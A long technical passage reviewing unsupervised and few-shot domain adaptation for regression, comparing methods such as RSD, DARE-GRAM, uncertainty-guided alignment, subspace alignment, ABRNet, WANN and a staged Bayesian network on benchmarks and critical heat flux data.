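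Suppose a classifier's last layer gives class A the score $3z_1+2z_2$ and class B the score $z_1+3z_2$, and the classifier picks the higher one. For the features $(2,2)$, the scores are 10 and 8. If alignment shrinks the features by 20%, to $(1.6,1.6)$, the scores become 8 and 6.4. The classifier still picks A, although its probability for A drops from 88% to 83%. If the scores also contain constants, an input near the boundary can change class. If a regressor predicts $3z_1+2z_2$, the same change shrinks all its predictions by 20%, including this one, which falls from 10 to 8.

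The shrinkage lowers R² more when the average output is further from zero. Suppose the target outputs average 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and the predictions were perfect before the shrinkage. The mean squared error is then $0.04\times(10^2+2^2)=4.16$. This exceeds the outputs' variance of 4, so R² drops from 1 to −0.04. If the outputs had averaged zero, R² would have dropped only to 0.96.

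Adversarial training can cause such shrinkage. In the earlier numerical example, the source feature was 1, the target feature was 3 and the domain loss was 0.31. Moving both features 20% closer to their midpoint raises the loss to 0.37, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to increase this loss. But the domains are no harder to tell apart, because a classifier with a 25% larger weight would separate them as well as before.

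*Representation Subspace Distance for Domain Adaptation Regression* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that aligning the features of a deep network changes their scale, and that regression is not robust to this change, while classification is. If source and target features shrink together, training on the source labels will increase the regressor's weights to compensate. But if the target features shrink relative to the source features, the regression loss does not change, because the target features have no labels.

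Not everyone agrees that the original scale has to be preserved. In *WhiteCon*, Sim and Kim (2026) compared the overall size of the features (the square root of the sum of their squared entries) for a task that predicts head angles from images. The size was 19.8 without alignment. Chen and colleagues' method stayed closest to this, at 20.9, while MMD reached 26.4 and still had the second-lowest error of the methods compared. This is weak evidence, because MMD's mean error was 5.51 compared with 5.57 without alignment, a difference smaller than the variation between MMD's runs. Training also included 50 labelled target images, which could have helped the regressor adjust to a new scale.

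### Regression features vary in few directions

With a linear regressor $r(z)=w\cdot z+b$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to a feature vector is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\left(y-w\cdot z-b\right)^2=-2\left(y-w\cdot z-b\right)w$$

The gradient of the regression loss with respect to the features is a multiple of the same vector $w$ for every input, so at any moment the loss pushes all features along a single line. The gradients of a ten-class classifier can span up to nine independent directions, so its features are more likely to spread out.

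Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment*, measured the result in trained regression networks.

| Task | Features in the network | Features that vary at all | Independent directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a digit in a street photograph | 2,048 | 353 | 14 |
| Age from a face | 2,048 | 2,041 | 76 |
| Head angle (average of several models) | 2,048 | 713 | 34.5 |
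| House prices from tabular data | 100 | 45 | 40 |

The collapse is much milder for house prices, where the network is small, than for the three image tasks. Engineering models with a handful of inputs may be more like the house-price network, so the numbers from the image tasks may not apply to them.

*Uncertainty-Guided Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Regression* (Nejjar, Frusque and colleagues, 2024) argues that alignment fails in regression because the features follow the output so closely that they contain little information about the input shift. A domain classifier may then do little better than chance even though the inputs plainly differ, so its gradient gives the encoder little guidance.

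A network can safely discard information that has no bearing on the output, but it learns what to discard from source inputs alone. It may ignore an input that was nearly constant in the source but matters in the target, or its features may respond erratically to values absent from the training data. Nejjar and colleagues show a related effect in a model that predicts how full a battery is. They trained it on data recorded at −20 °C, and its predictions covered a narrower range as the target temperature rose.

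### RSD: matching directions

Chen and colleagues' remedy, representation subspace distance (RSD), compares the directions in which features vary and disregards how far they extend. Suppose each batch has $b$ inputs and the encoder produces $p$ features. Put the source feature vectors side by side as the columns of a $p\times b$ matrix $F_S$, and do the same for the target. A singular value decomposition splits each matrix into three factors:

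$$F_S=U_SD_SV_S^\top,\qquad F_T=U_TD_TV_T^\top$$

The columns of $U_S$ and $U_T$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The diagonal matrices $D_S$ and $D_T$ contain the scale, and RSD leaves them out. The singular values of $U_S^\top U_T$ are the cosines of the principal angles $\theta_i$ between the two sets of directions, and the loss adds up their sines:

$$L_{\mathrm{RSD}}=\sum_i\sin\theta_i$$

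If the source features lie along $(1,0)$ and the target features along $(0.8,0.6)$, the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8 and the loss is 0.6. Shrinking the target features by 20% changes $D_T$ but not $U_T$, so the loss stays at 0.6 and does not push the encoder to shrink them. Two domains can also share directions but differ in which are important, so a second term, the bases mismatch penalty, matches the order of the directions.

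RSD does not correct an existing difference in scale. If target features point along $(1,0)$ but are half as long as they should be, the RSD loss is zero, and a regressor without an intercept will predict half the correct value.

RSD also has a practical limit in small networks. If the batch has at least as many inputs as there are features, both sets of directions usually fill the whole feature space, so all angles are zero and RSD has nothing to align (Nejjar, Wang and Fink, 2023, *DARE-GRAM*). This would happen in a network with 20 features and batches of 36. The gradient also becomes very large when two singular values are nearly equal. Nejjar and colleagues ran into numerical errors with batches above 64, and Adachi and colleagues could not get RSD to work on the house-price data.

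### DARE-GRAM: matching the inverse Gram matrix

Nejjar, Wang and Fink start from the regressor. Let $Z$ be the matrix with one row of features per input, and $Y$ the outputs. The weights that minimise the squared error are

$$\hat\beta=(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top Y$$

The Gram matrix $Z^\top Z$ measures how strongly the features vary and how they vary together. A single regressor can serve both domains only if $\hat\beta$ is about the same in each. Without target labels, $Z_T^\top Y_T$ is unknown, but $(Z_T^\top Z_T)^{-1}$ can be computed from the features alone, so DARE-GRAM matches it to $(Z_S^\top Z_S)^{-1}$ from the source domain.

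Matching the source and target features can still leave the inverses of their Gram matrices far apart. For example, two features might have a Gram matrix with diagonal entries 100 and 1 in the source, and 100 and 0.25 in the target, with zeros elsewhere. The two matrices look almost the same, but their inverses have diagonal entries 0.01 and 1 in the source, and 0.01 and 4 in the target. Directions with small eigenvalues dominate the inverse, and most directions in a collapsed feature space have small eigenvalues.

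For the same reason, the full inverse is unstable, and it does not exist at all when the batch is smaller than the number of features. The method therefore works with the strongest directions only:

1. Compute the eigenvalues $\ell_1\ge\ell_2\ge\dots$ and eigenvectors $v_1,v_2,\dots$ of each Gram matrix. Keep the first $k$, with $k$ large enough for their eigenvalues to make up a chosen share of the total in both domains.
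2. Form the pseudo-inverse $G^+=\sum_{i\le k}\frac{1}{\ell_i}v_iv_i^\top$ for each domain.
3. Compare the pseudo-inverses column by column, using the cosine of the angle between corresponding columns:

$$L_{\mathrm{angle}}=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left(1-\cos\left(G^+_{S,j},G^+_{T,j}\right)\right)$$

4. Compare the eigenvalues, which contain the scale:

$$L_{\mathrm{scale}}=\sqrt{\sum_{i\le k}\left(\ell_{S,i}-\ell_{T,i}\right)^2}$$

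5. Minimise $L_y+\lambda_1L_{\mathrm{angle}}+\lambda_2L_{\mathrm{scale}}$.

Shrinking the target features by 20% multiplies the eigenvalues of their Gram matrix by 0.64, and $L_{\mathrm{scale}}$ pushes them back. DARE-GRAM therefore corrects the scale, whereas RSD only avoids changing it. The correction assumes that source and target features should have the same scale, which is doubtful if the target outputs have a wider spread. DARE-GRAM also cannot detect conditional shift, because it does not use $Z_T^\top Y_T$.

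An ablation on dSprites, synthetic images of simple shapes, shows how much each part contributes. The network has to predict each shape's size and position. The domains differ only in appearance: coloured shapes, shapes on visual noise, and shapes on pieces of the painting *The Scream*. The errors are sums over the three outputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Training | Colour to Scream | Noise to Scream |
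|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| RSD | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Angles of the Gram matrix, not inverted | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Angles of the inverse | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Scale only | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Angles of the inverse and scale | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Correcting the scale alone removes three quarters of the error in the first task, which is good evidence for Chen and colleagues' diagnosis. It removes very little in the second task, so scale cannot be the whole explanation.

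### Uncertainty-guided alignment

If regression features contain too little information to align, one response is to make the network predict more than a single number. Uncertainty-guided alignment (UGA), the method of Nejjar, Frusque and colleagues, trains the network to predict its own uncertainty as well. It uses deep evidential regression, which replaces the single output with four, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that describe a distribution over possible answers:

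$$y\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2),\qquad \mu\sim\mathcal N(\gamma,\sigma^2/\nu),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\Gamma^{-1}(\alpha,\beta)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the prediction. The expected noise in the data is $\beta/(\alpha-1)$, and the uncertainty about the prediction itself is that value divided by $\nu$. Writing $\Omega=2\beta(1+\nu)$, the loss for one labelled point is the negative log-likelihood

$$L_{\mathrm{NLL}}=\frac12\ln\frac{\pi}{\nu}-\alpha\ln\Omega+\left(\alpha+\frac12\right)\ln\left((y-\gamma)^2\nu+\Omega\right)+\ln\frac{\Gamma(\alpha)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\frac12)}$$

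plus a multiple of $|y-\gamma|(2\nu+\alpha)$, which penalises confident errors. UGA adds an alignment term to this loss, usually MMD. One version aligns the features, which now have to support the uncertainty estimate as well as the prediction. The other aligns only the three uncertainty outputs $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With four outputs, the gradient can push the features in up to four directions at once.

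The same paper gives a lower bound on what perfect alignment costs. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the features are less informative about the output in the target than in the source, measured as mutual information. If the features match perfectly and the outputs are normally distributed given the features, the lowest possible target error exceeds the lowest possible source error by at least

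$$\sigma^2\left(e^{2\Delta}-1\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the source output that remains when the input is known. For normal distributions with the same total variance, losing $\Delta$ of information multiplies the unexplained variance by $e^{2\Delta}$, hence the exponential. A $\Delta$ of 0.1 costs at least 22% of $\sigma^2$, and 0.5 costs at least 172%. Like the joint error, $\Delta$ cannot be estimated without target labels. For a deterministic simulation $\sigma^2$ is zero, so the bound gives no information there.

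On the battery task, Nejjar and colleagues tested transfer between two manufacturers and five temperatures. From LG to Panasonic cells, the average R² over 20 temperature pairs was −0.43 without adaptation, 0.53 with MMD, 0.57 with DARE-GRAM and 0.77 with UGA. From Panasonic to LG, it was 0.78 with DARE-GRAM and 0.79 with UGA. For the largest temperature change, from 25 °C to −20 °C, UGA reached only 0.10 from LG to Panasonic, which was better than MMD's −0.14 but hardly better than always predicting the average.

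### Subspace alignment at test time

Adachi and colleagues accept feature collapse and align only the directions that remain in use. Their method, significant-subspace alignment (SSA), adapts a trained model without the source data. It needs a few stored statistics and unlabelled target inputs, so it is still a form of adaptation.

After source training, compute the mean $m_S$ and covariance matrix of the source features. Store the mean and the $K$ eigenvectors $v_k$ with the largest eigenvalues $\ell_k$, which are the variances along those directions. (The default is $K=100$.) For each batch of target inputs, express the features in these directions, $\tilde z_k=v_k\cdot(z-m_S)$, and compute the mean $m_k$ and variance $s_k^2$ of each $\tilde z_k$. The loss is

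$$L_{\mathrm{SSA}}=\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1+|w\cdot v_k|\right)\left[\frac{m_k^2+\ell_k}{s_k^2}+\frac{m_k^2+s_k^2}{\ell_k}-2\right]$$

The bracket is zero when the target mean and variance equal those of the source. If the target features have the right mean but a standard deviation 20% lower, $s_k^2=0.64\,\ell_k$ and the bracket is 0.20. The factor in front gives more weight to directions that affect the prediction. Training adjusts only the scale and shift parameters of the network's normalisation layers, which limits how much it can degrade the model.

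The method has to select directions because its loss divides by variances. When Adachi and colleagues applied the same kind of loss to all the raw features, training diverged on the digits and the house prices because many features had no variance. It worked on faces and head angles, with R² values of 0.71 and 0.75, slightly below SSA's 0.73 and 0.78.

The comparison with DANN is unfavourable to adversarial training. The table gives R² on the target.

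| Source and target | No adaptation | DANN | RSD | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street digits to handwritten digits | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Clean to corrupted faces | −0.68 | −0.61 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Head angles, between men and women | 0.71 | 0.52 | failed in one task | 0.78 |
| House prices, inland to coast | 0.61 | not tested | failed | 0.64 |

DANN did worse than no adaptation in two of its three tests. SSA improved on the unadapted model in all four tests, though only slightly on house prices, the one tabular problem. A model fine-tuned on coastal labels reached 0.73 on house prices.

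### Two regressors that disagree

The remedies so far drop the domain classifier. *Adversarial Bi-Regressor Network for Domain Adaptive Regression* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ABRNet, which keeps adversarial training but trains the encoder mainly against two regressors. Two regressors that both fit the source labels should agree on target inputs that resemble source inputs. Where they disagree, the source labels don't determine the answer. This disagreement resembles the discrepancy distance of Mansour and colleagues, which also measures how much two candidate models can differ.

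Training repeats three steps:

1. Train the encoder and both regressors on the labelled source data.
2. Hold the encoder fixed. Train the regressors to make their responses to target inputs less similar, while keeping the source error low.
3. Hold the regressors fixed. Train the encoder to make their responses to target inputs more similar.

Maximising the difference between the two predictions directly would be risky, because a predicted number has no upper limit and the regressors could drift far from any plausible answer. Xia and colleagues therefore combine each regressor's prediction with the values of its hidden layer, which lie between 0 and 1. For target input $i$ this gives vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the similarity is

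$$L_s=\sum_{i\in T}\frac{\sum_d a_{id}b_{id}}{\sum_d\left(a_{id}+b_{id}-a_{id}b_{id}\right)}$$

This is a smooth version of the size of two sets' overlap divided by the size of their union. It is an imperfect measure of agreement, since two identical vectors score 1/3 if all their entries are 0.5, and 1 if all their entries are 1. Step 3 can therefore raise the score by pushing hidden values towards 1 without bringing the regressors closer together.

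Xia and colleagues expected this to be too weak for large shifts, so they added a domain classifier that compares two mixtures of the inputs. One is 70% source and 30% target, and the other is the reverse. The mixtures are closer together than the original domains, so they are easier to align.

One test of ABRNet was to locate a robot in a flat from radio and motion signals after someone had moved the furniture. The data had 750,000 labelled source points and 650,000 target points. With pairs of sensors, the mean squared error was 1.40 without adaptation, 1.25 with DANN and 1.04 with ABRNet. With three or four sensors, the errors were 0.94, 0.85 and 0.67, in the same order. RSD failed within a few iterations.

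With few source labels, agreement between the regressors would be much weaker evidence. Both could extend the same wrong trend beyond the source data, and the encoder would then get no training signal to correct it.

### Reweighting source points

All these methods change the features, and in some problems this is a mistake. *Adversarial Weighting for Domain Adaptation in Regression* gives a simple example. The source inputs are spread evenly over 0 to 2 and the target inputs over 1 to 3, and the output equals the input everywhere. The simplest way to match the two distributions is to give the target input $x$ the same feature as the source input $x-1$. This removes the shift between the domains, which is needed to predict the output, so every target prediction is 1 too low. A straight line fitted to the original source data would have predicted the target outputs exactly.

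The paper's own method, the weighting adversarial neural network (WANN), leaves the features alone and gives each labelled point a weight. It requires some target labels. Besides the predictor $h$, it trains a network $q$ that outputs weights and a second predictor $h'$ that acts as the adversary:

$$\min_{h,q}\;\max_{h'}\;\sum_i q(x_i)\left(h(x_i)-y_i\right)^2+\frac1n\sum_{j\in T}\left(h'(x_j)-y_j\right)^2-\sum_i q(x_i)\left(h'(x_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

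The sums over $i$ cover all labelled points, and the sum over $j$ covers the $n$ labelled target points. Training makes the adversary accurate on the weighted points and inaccurate on the target points. Collecting the terms that contain $q$ shows that the weights rise wherever the adversary's error is larger than the predictor's. These points tend to resemble the target, so the weighted sample gradually becomes more like it. Limiting the size of the parameters in $q$ keeps the weights smooth, so the fit does not depend on only a few points.

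The main test was to count vehicles in traffic camera images. It used about 10,000 labelled images from three cameras and about 5,000 target images from a fourth, of which between 20 and 200 were labelled. The table gives the mean absolute error in vehicles.

| Labelled target images | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels only | 3.05 | 2.69 | 2.43 | 2.16 |
| All labels, equal weights | 3.20 | 2.91 | 2.63 | 2.24 |
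| DANN | 4.92 | 4.01 | 3.26 | 2.71 |
| WANN | 2.79 | 2.48 | 2.26 | 1.98 |

With 20 target labels, DANN's error was 54% higher than with ordinary training on the same labels. A small enough $\lambda$ would have made DANN almost equivalent to ordinary training, so the values tried were probably all too large. CORAL matched source and target features most closely, but it also had the highest error with 20 labels, 5.37.

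Most of WANN's advantage comes from reweighting itself. Kernel mean matching, an older method that derives the weights from the inputs alone, had the same error as WANN with 20 labels and only slightly more with 200. In the example with inputs from 0 to 3, reweighting would do no better than ordinary training, but it would avoid the damage caused by aligning features.

### Benchmark comparisons with DANN

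The comparisons that established the regression methods date from 2021 to 2024. Besides dSprites, they used MPI3D and Biwi. In MPI3D, the network predicts two rotation angles from images of a robot arm, which are real photographs, realistic renderings or simple renderings. In Biwi, it predicts three head angles, and one domain has 5,874 images of women while the other has 9,804 images of men. The table gives the summed mean absolute error, with outputs scaled from 0 to 1, averaged over all pairs of domains.

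| Method | dSprites | MPI3D | Biwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.498 | 0.377 | 0.335 |
| MMD | 0.377 | 0.278 | 0.325 |
| DANN | 0.315 | 0.283 | 0.335 |
| RSD | 0.237 | 0.205 | 0.280 |
| ABRNet | 0.217 | not tested | not tested |
| DARE-GRAM | 0.164 | 0.160 | 0.260 |
| UGA with MMD | 0.060 | 0.16 | not tested |

DANN clearly helps on the two large datasets but not on Biwi, the smallest. The methods designed for regression do better than DANN on all three. UGA's large lead on dSprites may come partly from its training procedure. Nejjar and colleagues switched off batch normalisation and used a different optimiser, but their figures for the older methods are identical to those published in 2023.

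These benchmarks are favourable to alignment. Each dSprites domain has 737,280 images, all labelled in the source, and the same shapes, sizes and positions occur in every domain. The outputs therefore have identical distributions, and only the appearance of the images changes. Few engineering problems are like this. (Setinek and colleagues have since tested DARE-GRAM on industrial simulations.)

Recent comparisons with smaller datasets show a narrower gap. Sim and Kim gave every method 1,500 to 5,600 labelled source images and 15 to 50 labelled target images. QMUL is another set of head images. The errors are mean absolute errors on the original output scales.

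| Method | Biwi | QMUL | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 6.00 | 10.86 | 5.09 |
| DANN | 5.83 | 10.63 | 4.97 |
| RSD | 5.73 | 10.79 | 4.78 |
| DARE-GRAM | 5.93 | 10.72 | 3.78 |
| WhiteCon | 4.71 | 9.35 | 2.04 |

On the head images, DANN, RSD and DARE-GRAM are nearly tied and barely better than no alignment. DARE-GRAM has a clear lead only on MPI3D. Sim and Kim's method, WhiteCon, rescales each domain's features to unit variance and removes the correlations between them. It also trains the network to respond consistently to altered copies of the same target image. This consistency training accounts for much of WhiteCon's advantage, and it has no obvious equivalent for a table of design parameters. Sim and Kim also chose WhiteCon's settings using 30 to 100 additional labelled target images, more than they used for training.

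In *XPASS-Vis*, Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors in scale from errors in order. They predicted how 129 people would rate images in one domain, such as fashion, from those people's ratings in another, such as art. They tuned the methods on source data only and gave them no target ratings. Rank correlation measures whether the predictions put the images in the right order. Concordance also measures whether the predicted values have the right scale and offset.

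| Method | Rank correlation | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.145 | 0.078 |
| DANN | 0.194 | 0.141 |
| CORAL | 0.254 | 0.162 |
| RSD | 0.277 | 0.160 |
| DARE-GRAM | 0.280 | 0.152 |
| Trained on target ratings | 0.470 | 0.423 |

RSD and DARE-GRAM have much higher rank correlation than DANN, but they started from a model that CORAL had already adapted, so much of that lead comes from CORAL. Their concordance is only slightly higher than DANN's and slightly lower than CORAL's. If their main benefit were a better feature scale, it should have appeared in concordance.

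## Training with a few target labels

A few target labels can correct errors that alignment leaves in place, such as a wrong scale or a constant offset. In experimental work, however, a target input usually comes from the same costly measurement as its label, so a project with few target labels often also has few target inputs. The domain classifier then has to compare the source and target distributions using perhaps a hundred target points.

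### How a small sample misleads the domain classifier

Suppose the encoder produces 256 features, and the training set has 75 source points and 75 target points. A plane separates them if there are weights $u$ and a constant $b$ such that $u\cdot z_i+b$ equals 1 for every target point and −1 for every source point. These are 150 linear equations in 257 unknowns, and they have a solution whenever the points are in general position, which here means that no point lies in the flat subspace through the others. A solution exists even if we assign the domain labels by tossing a coin, so perfect separation of the training points is not evidence that the two distributions differ.

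For $N$ points in general position with $p$ features, the share of all possible labellings that a plane can separate is

$$2^{1-N}\sum_{k=0}^{p}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

With 256 features, a plane can separate every labelling of up to 257 points and half of the labellings of 514 points. Regression features often vary in far fewer directions, which makes memorising harder. With 14 directions, as in the street-digit network described earlier, a plane can separate almost none of the labellings of 150 points. But a domain classifier with hidden layers can still memorise any of them if it is wide enough, because it is not restricted to planes.

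If the classifier predicts the domain of every training point with near certainty, its gradient vanishes, just as it does when the domains really are far apart. Before that, the gradient partly reflects accidental differences between individual points, which the encoder can remove without bringing the distributions closer. *Smoothness Similarity Regularization for Few-Shot GAN Adaptation* (2023) describes a similar problem in image generation, where the discriminator (the counterpart of the domain classifier) tends to memorise a very small training set and the generated images lose variety as a result.

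The proxy A-distance uses held-out points, so memorising does not inflate it, but it is imprecise when there are few of them. Holding out half of the 150 points leaves 75 for the test, so the error rate of a classifier that can only guess has a standard error of 0.058. The distance changes four times as fast as the error rate, so two identical distributions could easily give any value between −0.45 and 0.45. The sampling term in the error bound was already too large to be informative with 1,000 points per domain. With 75 points and the same VC dimension and confidence as before, it is 2.6 in the version that Ganin and colleagues use, although the distance itself cannot exceed 2.

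### Pairs of inputs

Motiian, Jones and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Few-Shot Adversarial Domain Adaptation* that the standard adversarial loss cannot work with so few target points. Their method gives the domain classifier pairs of inputs instead of single inputs, so that each labelled target input appears with many source inputs. The classifier has to determine whether a pair is mixed (one source input and one target input) or source-only, and whether its two inputs have the same class. The encoder learns to make mixed pairs look like source-only pairs, separately for same-class and different-class pairs. This uses the target labels to stop the encoder from mapping a target cluster onto a source cluster with a different output, which an ordinary domain classifier cannot do.

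The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the source and target are two collections of handwritten digits. The middle row shows the same group's earlier method, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart without an adversary.

| Target labels per digit | 1 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 82.3 | 85.7 | 88.6 |
| Pairs without an adversary | 85.0 | 90.1 | 92.9 |
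| Pairs with an adversary | 89.1 | 91.9 | 94.4 |

The adversarial part adds 4.1 percentage points with one label per digit, but only 1.5 with seven. With seven labels per digit, most of the gain over fine-tuning comes from pairing alone.

Regression has no classes, so applying the method to it requires choosing how close two outputs must be to count as a match. Pairing also adds no information about the target domain. Combining 75 target inputs with 5,000 source inputs gives 375,000 pairs, but these contain only 75 different target inputs, which a large classifier can still memorise.

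### Restraining the classifier

Furlong and colleagues kept the ordinary domain classifier in their heat-flux work but limited its ability to memorise. They searched over classifiers with one to four layers of 32 to 256 neurons, together with a penalty on large weights and dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step. Small size alone gives little protection against memorising, because even a single layer of 32 neurons has more than 8,000 parameters when its input has 256 features.

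They also drew equal numbers of source and target inputs for every batch. Without this, a classifier trained on 5,000 source and 75 target points could label every input "source" and be right 98.5% of the time. If it gave every input a 1.5% probability of being a target, its loss would be only 0.08, without using the features. Balanced batches remove this shortcut, but each target point then appears about 67 times in every pass through the source data, which makes it easier to memorise.

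Early stopping is therefore important. Furlong and colleagues found that the validation loss of the classifier fluctuated too much to serve as a stopping rule, and combined it with a second measure:

$$S=\left|\mathrm{AUC}-0.5\right|+0.5\,\max\left(0,\ln 2-L_d\right)$$

The AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random target input as more likely to be a target than a random source input. A classifier that can only guess has an AUC of 0.5 and a loss of at least $\ln 2$, so the score is 0. With an AUC of 0.7 and a loss of 0.60, the score is 0.25. Training stops when the score no longer falls.

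With small samples, this score can indicate perfect alignment even when a better classifier could separate the domains. A classifier that has memorised its training points without learning anything general will have an AUC near 0.5 on validation points. Its validation loss will be above $\ln 2$, because its predictions are confident and often wrong, so the second term will be zero. The proxy A-distance would be a useful but imprecise second check.

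### The staged Bayesian network

The method of Furlong and colleagues, the staged Bayesian domain-adversarial network, separates the tasks that DANN carries out together:

1. The encoder and regressor learn from the labelled source data, with mean squared error as the loss.
2. The regressor stays fixed while the domain classifier learns to separate source from target features. The encoder receives only the reversed gradient of the domain loss.
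3. The encoder and regressor become a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight in place of a single value. This network trains on the target labels alone.

Freezing the regressor in the second stage should make training steadier, because the regression loss no longer competes with the domain loss. But the encoder and classifier are still trained against each other, and no gradient now keeps information about the output in the features. An encoder that gave every input the same features would fully satisfy this stage's objective. The only protections are starting the encoder from the source-trained weights and stopping training early. Furlong and colleagues also monitored the source predictions, which reveals damage to the source relation but not to the target relation.

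The third stage has to repair any such damage. For $N_T$ labelled target points, its loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{i=1}^{N_T}\left[\frac12\ln\left(2\pi\hat\sigma_i^2\right)+\frac{(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{2\hat\sigma_i^2}\right]+\frac{\beta}{N_T}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q\,\|\,p\right)$$

The network predicts both a value $\hat y_i$ and a noise variance $\hat\sigma_i^2$, and the first term is lower when the predictions are accurate and the variance is realistic. The second term measures how far the learned weight distribution $q$ is from a prior distribution $p$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Bayesian networks often use a prior centred on zero, but Furlong and colleagues centred theirs on the encoder weights from the second stage, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If $q$ has the same spread, moving the mean of one weight 0.1 away from the prior mean adds 0.5 to the divergence, and moving it 0.3 away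 adds 4.5. The penalty therefore keeps the network close to what it learned earlier. Its share of the loss falls as $N_T$ grows, so a larger target sample can move the weights further.

To make a prediction, the method draws 200 sets of weights and averages their outputs. The spread of the 200 predictions estimates the uncertainty due to limited data, and the average predicted variance estimates the noise in the measurements.

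### Tests on synthetic data and heat flux

Furlong and colleagues first tested the method on a five-input function made largely of sines and cosines. The target function has slightly different coefficients and frequencies from the source function, and a transformation $g$ first distorts three of its inputs. They used 5,000 source points for training. They compared the method with a network trained from scratch on target labels and with direct transfer, which fine-tunes a source-trained network on those labels. The table gives the mean relative error in per cent on 250 test points, with 95% confidence intervals from 20 runs.

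| Target training points | From scratch | Direct transfer | Staged network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 9.56 ± 0.47 | 9.19 ± 0.41 | 6.71 ± 0.21 |
| 150 | 7.29 ± 0.39 | 6.63 ± 0.38 | 4.43 ± 0.10 |
| 250 | 5.82 ± 0.33 | 5.25 ± 0.33 | 3.61 ± 0.09 |
| 500 | 4.01 ± 0.11 | 3.54 ± 0.11 | 2.75 ± 0.05 |

The staged network trained with 250 target labels had a lower error than the network trained from scratch with 500, so staged training helped at least as much as doubling the target labels. Direct transfer hardly helped when there were 75 labels.

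This result may not carry over fully to a real project. All runs used the same data and differed only in their random seeds, so the intervals do not show how much the results depend on which 75 points are measured. Furlong and colleagues also used another 250 labelled target points for validation, and chose among 80 configurations of the staged network by their validation error. Someone with only 75 labels would have to take the validation points out of those 75.

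It is also unclear how much input shift there was. The target outputs are $f(g(x))$, with the function's target parameters, but the description doesn't specify whether the network receives $x$ or $g(x)$. If it receives $x$, which ranges from 1 to 3 in both domains, the source and target inputs have the same distribution. The domains would then differ only by conditional shift, and the adversarial stage would have nothing to align.

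The heat-flux test used the tube measurements as the source and the 400 channel runs as the target, split into 320 for training, 20 for validation and 60 for testing. Over 100 random seeds, the mean relative error was 11.45% ± 0.45 with training from scratch, 9.27% ± 0.42 with direct transfer, and 7.43% ± 0.20 with the staged network.

These intervals also describe only the variation between seeds. With the staged network, the relative errors of the 60 test runs have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so a different choice of 60 runs could easily have moved the mean by more than a point. The ranking of the methods is more certain than the individual means, because all the methods were tested on the same runs.

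Of the 60 test runs, 17 lay outside the convex hull of the training inputs. Furlong and colleagues report only averages over all 60, so their results don't show how well the method extrapolates. An overall mean error of 7.43% could come from a mean of 5% for the 43 runs inside the hull and 13.6% for the 17 outside it, or from a mean of 7.43% in both groups.

All the neural networks did poorly on one test run, which had the lowest measured heat flux in the dataset (151 kilowatts per square metre). The from-scratch network's error on this run varied from 33% to 267% between seeds. The staged network's largest error averaged 78% because of this run, whereas the better tube formula was never off by more than 34%. In a safety analysis, such large errors could matter more than the improvement in the mean error.

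### The missing control

The three stages together work better than direct transfer, but the results do not show that alignment is the reason, because the two methods differ in more than the alignment stage. Both comparison networks are deterministic, with a single value for each weight instead of an average over 200 draws. They also lack a prior that holds the weights close to their starting values, which by itself could prevent overfitting on 75 points. The study does not include an experiment with source training and Bayesian fine-tuning but no adversarial stage. That experiment would show whether alignment is responsible for the improvement, and it would only require skipping a step.

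*Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of round tubes, compared a Bayesian network with an ensemble of 20 ordinary networks. With 7,350 training points, the mean error was 2.8% for the Bayesian network and 1.9% for the ensemble. With only nine points, the errors were 90% and 35%, and the Bayesian network predicted nearly the same heat flux for every input. Bayesian training alone therefore does not make up for scarce labels, which makes it somewhat more plausible that alignment contributed to the later results.

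But the two methods differ too much for this comparison to settle the question. The Bayesian network in the tube study had a prior centred on zero, whereas the staged method starts from weights that already encode the tube data. With a good starting point, the prior could help rather than hurt. Averaging also appears to help. A single network in an earlier study had an error of 48% with nine training points, compared with the ensemble's 35%, although the two set-ups may have differed in other ways.

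The Bayesian stage also provides uncertainty estimates, which are useful regardless of where the model's accuracy comes from. In the synthetic test, Furlong and colleagues found that the predicted uncertainties closely matched the actual errors. They suggest switching to a simpler, well-understood formula whenever the uncertainty is high. However, they checked the uncertainties using the model trained on 500 target points and test points from the same distribution, so the result is little evidence that the estimates would be reliable for a model trained with 75 labels or for inputs outside the training region.

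### Starting from a physical formula

A hybrid model uses the labels to correct an existing formula. If the formula predicts $f_0(x)$ and the measured value is $y$, the network learns the residual $y-f_0(x)$. The final prediction adds the two parts:

$$\hat y(x)=f_0(x)+\hat r(x)$$

The residual is often smaller and smoother than the output itself, so fewer labels are enough to learn it. In the tube study, the Biasi formula, a standard formula for tubes, had a mean error of 6.9%. The table compares the errors of networks with and without this formula.

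| Model | 7,350 training points | 9 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.9% | 35.4% |
| Ensemble correcting the Biasi formula | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| Bayesian network | 2.8% | 89.6% |
| Bayesian network correcting the Biasi formula | 2.8% | 9.6% |

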